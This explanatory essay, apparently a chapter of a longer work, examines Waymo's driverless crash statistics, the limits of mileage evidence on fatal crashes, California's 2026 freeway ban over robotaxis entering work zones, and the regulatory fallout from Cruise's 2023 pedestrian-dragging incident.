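Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that over that distance they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about three instead of 58).

To compare its taxis with human drivers, Waymo first counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports that federal rules require. It takes human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties and divides them by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Finally, it raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. The result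 is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

The last two steps both involve estimates, which affect the size of the cars' advantage but don't account for all of it. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. San Francisco, where the adjusted human rate is 6.71, accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Leaving the city out lowers the reduction to 73%. With both changes, the reduction is still about 60%.

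Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, offers independent support. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

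This is good evidence, but deciding which minor crashes people would have reported takes judgement, and IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo supplied. The comparison with average drivers also includes older cars with fewer safety features. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, summarised by Waymo, addressed this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars, so vehicle age probably explains little of the difference.

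These miles come from many versions of the software, so they provide weaker evidence about the latest one. The crash figures also omit failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving through a closed lane. Most important for California's decision, the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include them.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

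Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and the mileage is still too short to say much about them. Suppose that the 271.3 million miles had included no fatal crash. This is an assumption for the calculation and not Waymo's record, since Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. By the 3/*n* rule, with miles in place of trials, the highest rate consistent with such a record at 95% confidence would be

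3 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 11 per billion miles

The American average is a little over ten deaths per billion miles. A fleet that was exactly average would have about a 6% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash, so even a record with no fatal crashes would not quite show that the cars were better than average. One fatal crash would raise the bound to about 17 per billion miles.

The two figures aren't fully comparable either, because one counts fatal crashes and the other counts deaths, and the national average includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes.

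Waymo would have to drive 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash, five and a half times its present total, to show that its rate is below two per billion miles, about 80% better than average. As with the refund service, even a fleet with half that rate would probably fail this test by having a fatal crash before then. In practice Waymo will have to compare its count of fatal crashes with the number expected, as it already does for injuries, and that will take even longer.

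Serious injuries give indirect evidence about deaths. If human drivers would have had 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths and Waymo had three, it would be surprising if its cars killed as many people as human drivers do. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

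Both arguments depend on the assumption that Waymo's fatal crashes would resemble those of human drivers. This is reasonable for crashes caused by speeding and drunk driving, which the software largely eliminates, but less so for new kinds of failure, such as several cars following one another at speed into a road crew. A fleet could avoid nearly all the familiar crashes and still, on rare occasions, kill several people at once, and a low injury rate on city streets would not reveal that risk.

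### Why California closed the freeways

The DMV concluded that the cars' freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, its spokesperson pointed to the cars repeatedly entering construction zones where workers were present, and continuing to do so after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the freeway ban applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

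The absence of reported collisions is weak evidence that the entries were harmless. Even if the 11 incidents in the recall documents were independent, they would rule out only a collision probability above about 24% per entry. The incidents took place over 40 days, a rate of about 100 a year. If a taxi struck a worker in one of every hundred entries, an invented figure, the fleet would strike about one worker a year. A regulator who waited for an injury before calling these failures severe would be leaving workers exposed to the risk in order to learn how large it is.

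The failed repair probably mattered as much as the number of incidents. In June, Waymo could argue that it had found and corrected the causes. By November, the new incidents were a rebutting defeater for that argument, and the June safety argument could no longer support freeway driving without a better explanation.

The DMV could weigh the software's faults in city driving against a large, measured reduction in injuries, but it had no such figure for freeways. The two roles are also easy to separate because a taxi can usually reach its destination on ordinary streets. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so a person can again compensate for some of the software's failures. In the terms used for the refund agent, California reduced dependence on the software only where the evidence was weak.

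Human drivers also enter closed lanes and sometimes kill the people working there, so a ban would be hard to defend if Waymo's cars did so at a much lower rate. The DMV's public explanation doesn't compare the two rates, and Waymo's safety page doesn't give the freeway mileage needed to calculate the company's own. As the permit applicant, Waymo is better placed than the workers to supply that figure. School buses are a harder case for the DMV, because city service continues even though those failures also put vulnerable people at risk and apparently persisted after a fix. The lower injury rate may justify this overall, but it doesn't explain why children getting off a bus should accept a fault that Waymo has already tried to repair once.

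The freeway ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. Waymo has stopped driverless freeway trips in every state. Its recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that, at the end of November, the only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep these vehicles off freeways.

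### Averages and lives saved

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, has long argued against judging driverless cars by their average safety record alone. A human driver who negligently runs someone over can't use years of good driving as a defense, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a company's software more leniently. An average can also improve while risk shifts to a few people, as happened with the refund agent. With driverless taxis, those people would be road crews.

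The usual reply is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If driverless cars with a 20% lower death rate replaced 100 billion miles of average American driving a year, they would save roughly 200 lives a year. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video".

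This is a strong argument against demanding perfection before any deployment. It would also be a strong argument against removing Waymo's taxis from city streets, where they have a much better injury record than the drivers who would replace them. It is much weaker for freeways, because Waymo can keep preventing injuries in the city while it repairs the freeway software. Keeping the cars off freeways sacrifices only whatever safety they would have added there, which nobody has measured. Some riders will switch to human-driven taxis, which may expose them to more risk. That is a reason to resume freeway service promptly once there is evidence that the repair works, but not before then.

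Koopman's argument also has a limit. Any system that drives enough miles will eventually hurt someone through a mistake that looks negligent afterwards, and withdrawing the whole fleet each time would leave more driving to people who make such mistakes more often. A sensible regulator would use the average safety record to decide whether the service should exist, and the pattern of failures to decide where it may operate and what the company must fix.

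### Cruise and conduct after an accident

Cruise, General Motors' former rival to Waymo, shows that a regulator may withdraw acceptance for reasons other than the failure itself. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, but here it made her injuries worse.

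The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation three weeks later. A California State Assembly paper records that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not telling officials about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor connection and had not pointed out what happened after the first impact. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

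Cruise's silence didn't make its cars more likely to hit people, so they were as dependable as before under the second definition, which is based on how many failures occur. They were much less dependable under the original definition, because the DMV's reasons for trusting them came largely from Cruise. If a company leaves out the worst part of one accident, its other reports become less reliable too, including those about accidents that officials hear about from no one else. Suspending the permits was therefore reasonable even for an official who thought the dragging was a rare mistake that Cruise could fix.

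IIHS found that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the other companies do not, so regulators and others outside those companies still cannot work out how often their cars crash per mile.
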